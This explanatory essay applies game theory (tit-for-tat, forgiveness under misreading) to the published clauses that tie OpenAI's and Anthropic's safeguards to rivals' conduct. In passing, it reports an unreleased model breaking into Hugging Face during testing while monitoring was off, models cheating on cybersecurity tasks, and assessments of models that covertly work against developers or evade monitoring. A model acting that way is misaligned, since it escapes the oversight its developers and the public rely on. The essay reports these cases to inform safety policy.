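# Forgiving reciprocity in AI developers' safeguard clauses when rivals' conduct is misread

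## Safeguard clauses as a repeated game

A safeguard-matching clause is a published rule that ties an AI developer's safeguards to what rival developers do. Safeguards are measures that keep a powerful model from helping someone do great harm or doing it unaided. They include filters on dangerous answers, monitoring of users and the model, and security around the model's weights. The weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, and a thief could copy and run them. Some clauses allow a developer to weaken its safeguards if a rival releases a dangerous system without comparable protection. Others commit it to a higher standard as long as its rivals meet one too.

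Safeguard clauses are a form of reciprocity, which only works if each side reads the other correctly. A developer that wrongly believes a rival has dropped its safeguards may drop its own, the rival may respond in kind, and both end up less careful than either wanted to be. Game theorists have studied this failure for decades and have found several strategies that forgive some apparent offences while still discouraging real ones. They have published little about safeguard clauses specifically, so we mostly have to derive the implications for a clause from the standard models.

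### The published clauses

The clauses appear in frontier safety policies, which set out how developers will test their most advanced models for severe risks and respond to those risks. According to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, several companies began publishing such policies voluntarily in September 2023. Sixteen companies agreed to do so at the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, four more joined later, and the survey counted twelve published policies, including Google DeepMind's and Meta's. These policies don't have to include a clause about rivals, but OpenAI and Anthropic have each written their own, with wording specific enough to base a game-theoretic model on.

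OpenAI's clause is section 4.3, "Marginal risk", of its *Preparedness Framework* (2025). The framework tracks three areas of capability: biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. In each area, a model reaches the High threshold if it significantly increases the risk from an existing route to severe harm, and the Critical threshold if it opens a new route with no ready precedent. Severe harm means the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars. A High model needs adequate safeguards before OpenAI deploys it, and a Critical model needs them during development.

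The trigger in section 4.3 is that another frontier developer develops or releases a High or Critical system without safeguards comparable to OpenAI's. OpenAI reasons that this could raise the baseline risk in the world and limit how much its own safeguards can achieve. If it can "rigorously confirm" that this has happened, it may adjust the level of safeguards that it requires in that capability area, on three conditions:

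- OpenAI assesses that the adjustment does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
- It publicly acknowledges that it is making the adjustment.
- It keeps its safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and shares information to validate that claim. The stated purpose is to avoid "a race to the bottom on safety".

The clause permits OpenAI to adjust but does not require it to, since OpenAI wrote only that it "could" do so. The permission applies within one capability area, so a rival's carelessness about biology does not allow OpenAI to relax its cybersecurity safeguards. Section 4.2 also lists what OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, an internal group of company leaders, considers when it judges whether a model's safeguards are sufficient. One item is the baseline risk from other companies' deployments, including any public evidence of the safeguards on them. OpenAI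 did not attach the three conditions to that review, so a rival's conduct could in principle influence an ordinary deployment decision without any announcement under section 4.3.

Section 4.3 is apparently still in force, though OpenAI has announced that the document containing it will change. In July 2026, an unreleased OpenAI model broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during testing. Preliminary evidence then emerged that a forthcoming model, Astra, might meet the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. On 18 August, OpenAI wrote in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it would "evolve" the framework and that it needed a broader approach that builds on it. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) described this as a rewrite already in progress. Constantin's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after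 the Hugging Face breach* (2026) added that most of the document dates to December 2023.

OpenAI does not seem to have replaced the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework by early December 2026. In *Path to Astra*, of 1 September, it rated Astra as Critical under the existing framework and linked to *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), the announcement of the April 2025 version. Four weeks later, OpenAI wrote in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that it was still "working on a framework to codify these practices", meaning its new safety documentation for training runs. The contents of OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), of 17 November, still follow the old tracked categories and the High and Critical levels. In May 2026, OpenAI published a separate *Frontier Governance Framework* to meet legal requirements in California and the European Union. That document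 contains no clause about rivals, and OpenAI said when announcing it that the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks.

In April 2025 OpenAI wrote that it expected to update the framework again before any of its models reached a Critical level, but Astra reached that level before the update. An outsider could read this as bad faith or as events moving faster than the document, and a rival with its own safeguard clause would have to choose between these readings.

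Anthropic's earlier policies committed it to reducing the risk from its own models to an acceptable level whatever other developers did. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), cited here in version 3.4, effective 8 July, drops that commitment, citing a "collective action problem". Anthropic argues that if one developer paused to put safety measures in place while others pressed on without them, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful developer would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic therefore separates what it plans to do regardless of others from a more ambitious set of recommendations for the whole industry, which it says it cannot commit to following alone.

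Anthropic's own plans can differ widely from what it recommends for the whole industry. For models that could stand in for the rare experts needed to create novel biological weapons, it plans to extend protections at least as strong as its present ones, which it calls ASL-3, to more kinds of use. Its industry-wide recommendation would probably require security near SL4, a much more demanding level on a scale developed by the research organisation RAND.

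Appendix A contains three commitments that partly close this gap, each of which depends on what competitors do. Two of them apply only to "highly capable" models. Anthropic intends its threshold for automated research and development to capture that term. The threshold covers, roughly, models that could replace its entire research staff at competitive cost, or that plausibly account for a doubling in the pace of AI progress.

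The commitment headed "Anthropic in the lead" applies when Anthropic has, or is about to have, such a model and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. Anthropic will then require a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, and will delay development and deployment as needed until it has that argument or no longer believes its lead is significant.

"Competitors have strong safety measures" applies when Anthropic has strong evidence that *all* competitors who have a highly capable model, or soon will, can make strong arguments that catastrophic risk is contained. Anthropic will then meet or exceed their overall level of risk reduction, as best it can judge, and will again delay if necessary.

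"General upleveling" is broader and softer. If a competitor has adopted a measure that reduces Anthropic's priority risks significantly better than Anthropic's own equivalent, and Anthropic could adopt it at similar or lower cost, Anthropic will make "a significant effort" to match or beat that standard, but it does not promise to delay anything.

Anthropic expects that it will often lack the information to tell whether a scenario applies and will have to use its best judgment. The commitments also leave Anthropic free to act cautiously in other circumstances, and it writes that it would strongly consider a pause even if none of the three scenarios applies.

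OpenAI starts from a high standard and may lower it after a rival's confirmed lapse, whereas Anthropic starts from a minimum and adds safeguards once it has evidence of its rivals' good conduct. Without evidence, OpenAI's safeguards stay as they are and Anthropic's extra ones do not take effect. How forgiving each text is depends on its drafting, but the first question is why a developer would tie its safeguards to a rival's at all.

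### Keep or cut

The players are two developers, the clause-holder and its rival. At each major model release, each chooses whether to keep or cut its safeguards without knowing the other's choice for that release. Game theorists usually label a player's four possible payoffs T, R, P and S, for temptation, reward, punishment and sucker's payoff, and assign them the values 5, 3, 1 and 0.

| Own move | Other's move | Payoff | In numbers | With b and c |
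|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cut | Keep | T | 5 | b |
| Keep | Keep | R | 3 | b − c |
| Cut | Cut | P | 1 | 0 |
| Keep | Cut | S | 0 | −c |

This is the prisoner's dilemma. If the rival keeps its safeguards, the clause-holder gets 5 by cutting and 3 by keeping. If the rival cuts, the clause-holder gets 1 by cutting and 0 by keeping. Cutting is better either way, and the same holds for the rival, so two developers who each choose sensibly get 1 apiece when they could have had 3. The order T > R > P > S produces this result. For repeated play, theorists also require that 2R exceed T + S (here 6 against 5), so that the players cannot do better by taking turns exploiting each other.

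Anthropic's argument that the developers with the weakest protections set the pace closely resembles a prisoner's dilemma. Anthropic fears that a developer that keeps its safeguards while others drop theirs will bear the burden alone and lose the race. Real developers' payoffs may not fit the prisoner's dilemma, but the model is the place to start because the theory of forgiveness developed around it.

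The last column of the table gives a simpler version, which game theorists often call the donation game. Keeping safeguards costs a developer c per round and gives the other developer a benefit b, with b larger than c. OpenAI has published figures for part of its own cost. In August 2026 it estimated that its new monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the model activity it covers. It also paused reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for two weeks on the latest models it meant to deploy, and its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold. The benefit is harder to measure, but it would include fewer AI-assisted attacks in a world where both companies do business, and a smaller chance of a disaster that turns the public and lawmakers against the whole industry.

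The two versions differ in how much a developer gains by cutting, and this affects later results. With b and c, it gains c whatever the other developer does. With 5, 3, 1 and 0, it gains 2 if the other keeps and 1 if the other cuts.

### Why repetition can make keeping worthwhile

If developers played the game only once, neither would have a reason to keep its safeguards. But they release one model after another, and each can respond in its next release to what the other did in the last. A developer that gains by dropping its safeguards now may therefore lose more than it gained when its rival responds.

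The continuation weight δ, a number between 0 and 1, measures how much the next round counts relative to the present one. A payoff one round ahead is multiplied by δ, a payoff two rounds ahead by δ², and so on. A developer who receives 3 in every round forever therefore has a stream worth 3 + 3δ + 3δ² + … = 3/(1 − δ), which is 30 when δ = 0.9.

The number δ reflects both the players' impatience and the chance that the game stops. If δ is only the probability that another round follows, then a value of 0.9 means that the players expect ten rounds on average. Neither developer knows which round is the last, and cooperation depends on this. If both knew, they would both cut in that round, because neither could respond in a later one. They would then also cut in the second-to-last round, since restraint there could not preserve cooperation in the last, and the same reasoning applies to every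 earlier round, back to the first release.

In AI, δ could be low for an unusual reason. A developer that expects its next model to put it beyond reach of its competitors has little cause to care how they will respond afterwards. This is awkward for Anthropic's two stronger commitments, because they apply only to highly capable models. They would begin to bind at just the stage when developers have most reason to doubt that the game will go on as before. (That is an inference from the model and from Anthropic's definitions, and Anthropic does not discuss δ.)

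Suppose the clause-holder plays tit-for-tat, which starts by keeping and then copies the other side's last recorded move. The strategy became famous when Anatol Rapoport entered it in the computer tournaments that the political scientist Robert Axelrod ran around 1980, and it won. A player who uses it never cuts first, answers a cut with one cut, and goes back to keeping as soon as the other side does. For now, we assume that every developer sees exactly what the other did, so the recorded move is always the actual one.

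Suppose the rival knows that the clause-holder plays tit-for-tat. It might always keep. It might cut once, accept the reply in the next round while keeping its own safeguards, and so restore peace by the third. Or it might cut forever. With the payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0, the three plans are worth:

| Rival's plan | δ = 0.5 | δ = 0.6 | δ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always keep | 6.0 | 7.5 | 30.0 |
| Cut once, then keep | 6.5 | 7.7 | 29.3 |
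| Always cut | 6.0 | 6.5 | 14.0 |

At δ = 0.9 the rival does best by keeping. At 0.6 cutting once is slightly better, even though cutting permanently is clearly worse. By cutting once, the rival gains 2 now (5 instead of 3) and loses 3 in the next round (0 instead of 3), after which its payoffs are the same either way. Keeping is therefore at least as good as cutting once when 3δ ≥ 2, or δ ≥ 2/3. Permanent cutting stops being attractive at a lower threshold, δ = 1/2, so a brief, opportunistic lapse is harder to deter.

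In the version with b and c, the same comparison is even shorter. One cut saves the rival c now and costs it b in the next round, so it has no reason to cut as long as

δb ≥ c.

Permanent cutting gives the same condition here, because cutting saves the same c in every round. With b = 3 and c = 1, the condition holds for any δ of at least 1/3. Nearly every later result about forgiveness modifies this inequality. The right-hand side is what a cut saves and the left-hand side is what the reply takes away, so anything that makes the reply less likely or less severe shrinks the left-hand side.

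Repetition makes it possible, but not certain, that developers will keep their safeguards. Both developers always cutting safeguards is also stable, since neither gains by being the only one to keep them. Two developers playing tit-for-tat avoid this outcome only because the strategy starts by keeping safeguards.

### A clause over two releases

Suppose both developers have models at OpenAI's High level for cybersecurity, with b = 3, c = 1 and δ = 0.9. At the first release, the clause-holder ships its model with full monitoring and access controls, and the rival ships a comparable model without them. The clause-holder earns −1 and the rival earns 3. Over the following months, the clause-holder confirms what happened, announces that it is lowering its requirements for cybersecurity, and ships its second model with weaker safeguards. If the rival has meanwhile restored its own safeguards, the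 clause-holder earns 3 at the second release and the rival earns −1.

If the rival cuts its safeguards at the first release and restores them at the second, its two rounds are worth 3 − 0.9 = 2.1, valued at the first release. Keeping its safeguards both times would have been worth 2 + 1.8 = 3.8. If it cuts both times, it gets 3 and then 0, which is also worse than keeping them, and it still faces a clause-holder with weak safeguards at the third release. A rival will therefore keep its safeguards if it can work this out and believes that the clause-holder will act on its clause.

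That is roughly tit-for-tat, in which a player keeps its safeguards at first and then answers a cut with a cut. Section 4.3 resembles it only loosely. OpenAI may choose not to respond to a rival's cut. If it does respond, it must remain more protective than the rival, so the rival loses less than the full b and the threat is weaker than in the example. Section 4.3 also has no provision for returning to the old level once the rival restores its safeguards, whereas in tit-for-tat the return is automatic. OpenAI did not present the clause as a threat, either. Its stated reason is that a rival's release changes how much OpenAI's own safeguards can accomplish. The payoffs above assume, without establishing it, that relaxing those safeguards would hurt the rival.

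Anthropic's commitment on competitors with strong safety measures resembles the cooperative half of tit-for-tat, since Anthropic keeps its safeguards if its competitors keep theirs. But tit-for-tat starts by cooperating, while Anthropic starts by looking for evidence that its competitors are doing so. The commitment also requires good conduct from every relevant competitor, so one laggard among five is enough to release Anthropic from it, which a two-player model cannot show. The commitment for the case where Anthropic leads is hardly reciprocal, because there is no comparable rival to respond to. It resembles a unilateral promise to keep safeguards, with an exit once a comparable rival appears.

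The arithmetic so far assumes that each developer sees what the other did. Suppose instead that the rival kept its safeguards at the first release, but the clause-holder misread the evidence. The clause-holder still relaxes its own safeguards at the second release, penalizing the rival for a cut it never made. If the rival also plays tit-for-tat, it responds to this real cut by relaxing its safeguards at the third release. The natural remedy is for the clause-holder to forgive some of the cuts it records, but a rival that expects this has less to fear from cutting on purpose. Anyone drafting such a clause therefore has to decide how much forgiveness it can contain.

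## How developers misjudge each other's safeguards

A clause-holder can misjudge its rival in several ways, and a strategy that handles one kind of error well may handle another badly. The clause-holder raises a false alarm, at rate α, when it concludes that safeguards are missing from a model the rival released with all of them in place. It misses a cut, at rate β, when it believes the safeguards are intact but the rival has cut them.

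In an unintended lapse, the rival meant to keep its safeguards but failed, so they are missing. A clause-holder that records a cut is right about the facts and can be wrong only about the intention. In late discovery, the clause-holder reads the rival's conduct correctly, but only after one or both developers have released more models.

| Error | What the rival did | What the clause-holder records | What each side knows |
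|---|---|---|---|
| False alarm | Kept | Cut | The rival knows that it kept; the clause-holder does not know that its record is wrong |
| Missed cut | Cut | Kept | The rival knows that it cut and may guess that nobody noticed |
| Unintended lapse | Meant to keep, but failed | Cut | Once the rival notices, it knows that it failed and did not mean to |
| Late discovery | Cut | Kept at first, cut some releases later | The rival knows from the start; the clause-holder learns later |

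A developer can discover its own lapse by checking its systems against what it intended. It then knows that a rival's reply has a real cause and can accept it without retaliating, which is the idea behind contrite tit-for-tat.

After a false alarm, neither side has enough information to respond with contrition. The clause-holder has recorded a cut that only the rival knows did not happen, and the rival is unaware of the record. The rival therefore sees the clause-holder's response as an unprovoked cut and has nothing to be contrite about.

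In the donation game, the clause-holder could detect a false alarm from its own payoff, since it still receives b if the rival kept its safeguards. A real developer can hardly do that, because most of the benefit is attacks and disasters that do not happen, and nobody can trace their absence to one rival's conduct at one release.

### Documented lapses and disputed reports

In August 2026, as Constantin reported, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki said that monitoring was not running on the model involved in the Hugging Face incident because the company had underestimated the model's abilities. OpenAI presumably knew that monitoring was off but misjudged whether the model needed it. Rivals have only OpenAI's word for this, and a developer that had switched off monitoring to save computing power could offer the same explanation.

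OpenAI has since required its new monitoring for reinforcement learning on models at least as capable as its Sol model, and aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes of worrying activity. In September, it also said that developers should have structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run. Both measures should make lapses rarer, but neither directly helps rivals interpret OpenAI's conduct.

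The same case also comes closest to a documented missed cut. Before the incident, other developers had little reason to suspect that monitoring was off, so a rival tracking safeguards would probably have recorded OpenAI as having kept them in place. The rival would have corrected the entry only after the incident in July and the explanation on 18 August. Missed cuts are generally hard to document because nobody can write about one until someone discovers it.

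False alarms are hard to confirm because the public usually hears two accounts and cannot check either. In August 2026, the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks from the company's models, in July. OpenAI disputed this and said the team remained, according to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026). A rival that trusted the newspaper over OpenAI might have recorded a cut in safeguards. Even if the newspaper was right, a reorganisation is only indirect evidence about safeguards, because other staff could have taken over the work.

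TechCrunch's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time to test* recounts an earlier dispute over OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini models. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, said that it had relatively little time to test them, while OpenAI denied that it was compromising on safety. Both could be right, because a short test gives outsiders less evidence about a model but does not show that the developer removed any protection. A late safety report creates the same problem, because until it appears outsiders cannot tell whether the developer is still writing it or has nothing reassuring to publish.

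More testing does not always settle such questions. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) found cheating in 37.1% of the passes on a set of cybersecurity tasks. Earlier audits, which counted on different bases, reported rates of 0.3% and 3.4%.

Even assessors with unusual access can struggle to interpret a developer's evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how far AI speeds up research at Anthropic, which bears directly on Anthropic's threshold for a "highly capable" model. The evaluators wrote that much of the redacted evidence they saw had several plausible interpretations, and that they and Anthropic's own researchers remained significantly uncertain. A competitor with less access will probably do worse.

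### Outside assessors

Developers could reduce these errors by letting outside evaluators inspect their work. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that frontier developers give such evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access", including offices, badges and company laptops. He committed Anthropic to this unilaterally, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said OpenAI would follow, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026).

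On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced a pilot with four organisations. Apollo Research will examine whether models could covertly work against their developers' intentions and whether anyone would detect it. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, will review OpenAI's internal tests for deception and similar behaviour, and the interpretability company Goodfire will analyse what happens inside the models.

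A rival learns only what the assessors may publish, so the publication terms matter as much as the access. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes both. Transluce's staff get six weeks, starting in early December, with a handful of models and selected internal evaluations. They can ask for more access, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce writes that its access is not comparable to "employee-level" access. OpenAI may request redactions of non-public information, and Transluce may not publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. The complete findings go to the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

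Apollo Research has a team of six working inside OpenAI for four months. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes the conditions of the arrangement. OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, but may not request redactions merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may publish what it learns from employees only if OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo can disclose the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls such permissions "meta-transparency" rights. They help a rival judge how much it can infer from an absence of bad news.

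Critics think the pilot falls well short of Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the assessors seem to be allowed to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal messages (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships.

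The terms are still better than they were a year earlier. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) reproduced contract excerpts that required assessors to submit their work for OpenAI's written approval before publishing it.

Assessments on these terms will probably catch some safeguard cuts that rivals would otherwise miss, but not all of them. METR was candid about the pressures in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. It let each company withdraw silently before approving the release of any of its non-public information. It sometimes held back an unflattering claim that was neither solidly defensible nor especially relevant, and it tried not to invite comparisons between companies. These choices reduce false alarms by protecting developers from unfair accusations, but they make real cuts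 easier to miss. They also leave out the comparison between companies that OpenAI's clause requires.

Publication also takes time. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) describes principles under which OpenAI wants time to fix problems before assessors publish them. That is sensible if publication would expose a weakness, but it delays discovery. OpenAI published the system card for GPT-6.2 eleven weeks after rating Astra as Critical, so the findings of a four-month assessment may well concern a model that its developer has already replaced.

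### Public tests

Anyone with access to a released model can test some of its safeguards without the developer's permission. The security company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in early December 2026 to report how often attackers get past a model's protections against helping with chemical or biological weapons. The tracker covers 54 models on each of these tests, and Gray Swan keeps the test questions private so that developers cannot train on them. The rates below are the chance that a single attempt succeeds, so lower is better.

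| Model | Chemical weapons | Biological weapons |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI GPT-6.2 Astra | 1.4% | 2.9% |
| OpenAI GPT-6.2 Sol | 2.3% | 3.3% |
| Google DeepMind Gemini 4 Neon | 5.7% | 6.2% |

These tests are more useful for a safeguard clause than most public evidence, because they measure safeguards directly and are the same for every developer. But the results still need interpretation. Attackers broke Gemini 4 Neon's protections about four times as often as GPT-6.2 Astra's on chemical weapons and about twice as often on biological ones. Whether Google's safeguards are still "comparable" is a matter of judgment, and a developer with such a clause that defines the term too narrowly will treat an ordinary difference in quality as a cut in safeguards. The tests also leave out much of what a developer does to protect a model, such as securing its weights and controlling unreleased models.

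OpenAI and Anthropic have also run safety tests on each other's models. This lets each developer see its rival's results firsthand, but the test scenarios limit what it can infer. According to VentureBeat, Anthropic cautioned that such tests place models in simulated high-stakes situations rather than ordinary use.

### The proposed capability measure

In November 2026 Pachocki proposed that developers compare their models by perplexity, a score that is lower the better a model predicts text. Researchers calculate it from the model's loss, or prediction error, after pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from large amounts of text. Pachocki published OpenAI's scores, although he acknowledged that they give competitors "a clearer picture of where we stand" (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*).

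On 30 November Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, backed the measure in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They proposed that developers agree on limits to how capable AI may become relative to people, and pass each limit only after showing that they have adequate safeguards. The first limit would depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. In *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, Constantin (2026) noted that the proposal does not specify where that limit should be, who would check compliance, or what would happen to a developer that broke the rules.

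Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He published Anthropic's own loss curve and offered to collaborate on shared measures, but raised three objections to basing a limit on loss.

Kaplan's main objection is that loss doesn't measure what a model later learns from reinforcement learning. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, points out that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same loss but scored 127 and 149 on a general capability index. A Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), cites another example from Kaplan's article. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored only 137, so a limit on loss would have stopped the weaker model first.

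Kaplan also argues that a developer could evade a limit by changing its training in ways that worsen the loss figure without weakening the model, giving up almost nothing. This would lead to missed violations of the limit. The remaining objection is that a limit on pretraining would push developers towards more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan considers more likely to produce models that depart from human intentions.

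Another difficulty is that the published scores cannot yet be compared across companies. Faisal (2026) explains in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* that each developer measures loss on its own data and in its own units, so only the shapes of the two curves are comparable.

Even with a perfect measure of capability, developers would learn little about each other's safeguards. Two developers could have equally capable models while one monitors its users closely and the other hardly at all. The measure could still help with the part of a clause that concerns capability, such as OpenAI's High and Critical levels or Anthropic's judgment of whether it is in the lead.

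Some of the companion measures look more promising for judging safeguards themselves. Kaplan wants developers to track how well models can evade monitoring, alongside their overall capability after training and how much they accelerate AI research. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* includes figures on how well the company oversees its AI agents. If several developers published such figures on a common basis and outsiders checked them, a developer with a safeguard clause would have evidence much closer to what it needs.

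### Unknown error rates

Nobody has measured α or β for AI developers, so the values below are illustrative. To measure them, a researcher would need to know what each developer did at many releases and what its rivals believed at the time, and developers rarely publish either. Gray Swan's break rates can't be used instead, because they measure how often an attack succeeds rather than how often one developer misjudges another.

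Suppose a rival makes 100 releases and cuts its safeguards at five of them, with a false-alarm rate (α) of 5% and a miss rate (β) of 20%. On average, the clause-holder will record four of the five real cuts and nearly five false alarms from the other 95 releases, so more than half of the cuts on its record never happened. If the rival had cut its safeguards at 50 releases, the same error rates would produce 40 correct records and between two and three false alarms. A recorded cut is therefore much more likely to be real when the rival cuts its safeguards often.

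The clause-holder can demand stronger proof, as OpenAI does in section 4.3, but if the evidence stays the same, this usually lowers the false-alarm rate (α) and raises the miss rate (β). If a stricter standard reduced α to 1% and raised β to 50%, the clause-holder would record about one false alarm against the careful rival but miss half of the real cuts. Better evidence, such as an independent inspection or a common test, could lower both rates.

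## Tit-for-tat and generous tit-for-tat under noise

### Axelrod's tournaments

Tit-for-tat owes much of its reputation to two computer tournaments in which no player misread another's move. For the first, described in *The Evolution of Cooperation* (Axelrod, 1984), Axelrod invited game theorists to submit programs for the repeated prisoner's dilemma, with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, and received fourteen entries. Each program played 200 rounds against every other entry, a copy of itself, and a program that chose at random. Two players who always cooperated, the equivalent of keeping their safeguards, would score 600 points each, and two who never did would score 200 each. Axelrod ran the tournament five times to get steadier scores. Tit-for-tat, the simplest entry, came first with an average of 504.

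The eight entries that never cut first took the top eight places. They averaged between 472 and 504 points, while the best of the others averaged 401. These eight earned about 600 points from each other, so their ranking depended on how they scored against the rest. Tit-for-tat did well there because it answered a cut at once and then did not punish it further. A program that punished a single cut for the rest of the game scored 473, near the bottom of the eight.

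Tit-for-two-tats, a more forgiving program that defects only after the other side has defected twice in a row, would have won Axelrod's first tournament if anyone had entered it. Axelrod had sent it to the contestants as a sample. The second tournament drew 62 entries, and Axelrod gave each game a small chance of ending after every move so that nobody could plan for the last one. This time the biologist John Maynard Smith entered tit-for-two-tats, and it finished twenty-fourth.

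Tit-for-tat also won the second tournament. Some contestants had read the first results and expected lenient opponents. One of their programs, Tester, defected on every other move against any program that didn't retaliate. Tit-for-two-tats never responded because Tester never defected twice in a row. A safeguard clause that excused every first offence would have the same flaw, because a rival could read the rule and cut safeguards on every second release.

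Later researchers have questioned how far these victories generalise. In *Is Tit-for-Tat the Answer?*, Rapoport, Seale and Colman (2015) reanalysed the scores from the first tournament. (This is Amnon Rapoport, not the Anatol Rapoport who entered tit-for-tat.) They divided the fifteen programs into three groups, with the group winners meeting in a final, and tried all 756,756 possible divisions. Tit-for-tat won 11% of these tournaments, while the program that had originally come second won 30%.

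They also counted how many opponents each program outscored. Tit-for-tat came last on that measure, because a player who never defects first and answers each defection only once can never outscore its opponent. Some AI developers may care less about their own total than about staying ahead of a rival. Their game is harsher than Axelrod's, so his results don't show that reciprocity would serve them well.

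### One false alarm between two tit-for-tat players

Suppose both developers play tit-for-tat and are willing to keep their safeguards forever. The rival keeps its safeguards at the first release, but the clause-holder misreads the evidence and records a cut. After that, neither developer makes a mistake.

| Release | Clause-holder | Rival | Payoffs (clause-holder, rival) | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
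| 1 | Keeps | Keeps | 3, 3 | Both start by keeping |
| 2 | Cuts | Keeps | 5, 0 | The clause-holder answers a cut that never happened |
| 3 | Keeps | Cuts | 0, 5 | The rival answers the real cut at release 2 |
| 4 | Cuts | Keeps | 5, 0 | The clause-holder answers the real cut at release 3 |
| 5 | Keeps | Cuts | 0, 5 | The rival answers the real cut at release 4 |

The pattern then repeats. At release 3, the clause-holder returns to keeping its safeguards because it saw the rival keep at release 2, but the rival now cuts in response to the clause-holder's earlier cut. Each developer averages 2.5 points per release instead of 3. With b = 3 and c = 1, each averages 1 instead of 2. These averages may understate the harm to the public, since one of the two developers is always selling a model with weakened safeguards.

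Only another error can stop the exchange, but it can also make things worse. At release 4 the clause-holder cuts and the rival keeps. If the rival misses that cut, both keep at release 5 and the exchange ends. If the clause-holder instead raises a second false alarm, both cut at release 5 and continue cutting until one of them misses a cut.

In Axelrod's first tournament, a program called Joss played tit-for-tat, except that it defected 10% of the time after its opponent had cooperated. Against tit-for-tat, it first did this on the sixth move, and the two programs then took turns retaliating. On the twenty-fifth move, Joss defected unprovoked again. This started a second series of retaliations on the moves when each program had still been cooperating, so both defected for the rest of the game. They finished with 236 and 241 points, when cooperating throughout would have earned them 600 each.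 Joss defected on purpose, but tit-for-tat would have responded the same way if it had misread cooperation as defection.

Because real players misread each other, Axelrod reran the first tournament with a 1% chance that a player would misperceive any given choice, or about four misreadings in a 200-round game. Players defected a good deal more often, but tit-for-tat still came first. When a misreading drew tit-for-tat into a run of alternating retaliation, a second misreading could often end it, whereas many other programs were less forgiving and found it harder to recover. The rerun shows that tit-for-tat coped with noise better than a rather unforgiving field, but two tit-for-tat players can still do badly together.

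### The long-run share of kept safeguards

The usual repair is generous tit-for-tat, which forgives some recorded cuts at random. The player keeps at the start and after recording a keep, and keeps with probability q after recording a cut. *Multi-Agent Learning of Reactive Strategies in Iterated Games* (2026) describes any player who responds only to the other side's last move with two numbers, the probability of cooperating after cooperation and the probability of cooperating after defection. Tit-for-tat is (1, 0), generous tit-for-tat is (1, q), and a player who always cooperates is (1, 1).

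*Evolutionary games on graphs*, by Szabó and Fáth, gives a general formula for how often two such players cooperate in the long run. The formula can be extended to include false alarms and missed cuts in a few steps. Suppose both developers play generous tit-for-tat with the same q and the same error rates.

If the other developer kept its safeguards, a developer keeps its own unless it raises a false alarm and doesn't forgive it, so it keeps them with probability 1 − (1−q)α. If the other developer cut its safeguards, the developer keeps its own if it misses the cut, or if it records the cut and forgives it. The probability of this is β + (1−β)q, which equals q + (1−q)β.

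Let x be the share of releases at which each developer keeps its safeguards once the pattern has settled down. This share must reproduce itself from one release to the next:

x = x[1 − (1−q)α] + (1−x)[q + (1−q)β].

Solving for x gives

x = (q + (1−q)β) / (1 − (1−q)(1−α−β)).

With α = β = 0.05 and no forgiveness, x is 0.05/0.10, or 50%. It rises to 0.145/0.19, or about 76%, with a forgiveness rate of q = 0.1, and to about 92% with q = 1/3. The table adds other illustrative error rates.

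| False alarms (α) | Missed cuts (β) | q = 0 | q = 0.1 | q = 1/3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5% | 50% | 76% | 92% |
| 1% | 1% | 50% | 92% | 98% |
| 0.1% | 0.1% | 50% | 99% | 99.8% |
| 5% | 20% | 80% | 86% | 93% |
| 5% | 1% | 17% | 71% | 91% |

In the q = 0 column, two strict tit-for-tat players with equal error rates keep their safeguards half of the time, whether they err once in twenty releases or once in a thousand. Without forgiveness the formula reduces to β/(α+β), so only the ratio of the two error rates matters. Rarer errors start fewer feuds but also end fewer, so the share of time with safeguards in place stays the same.

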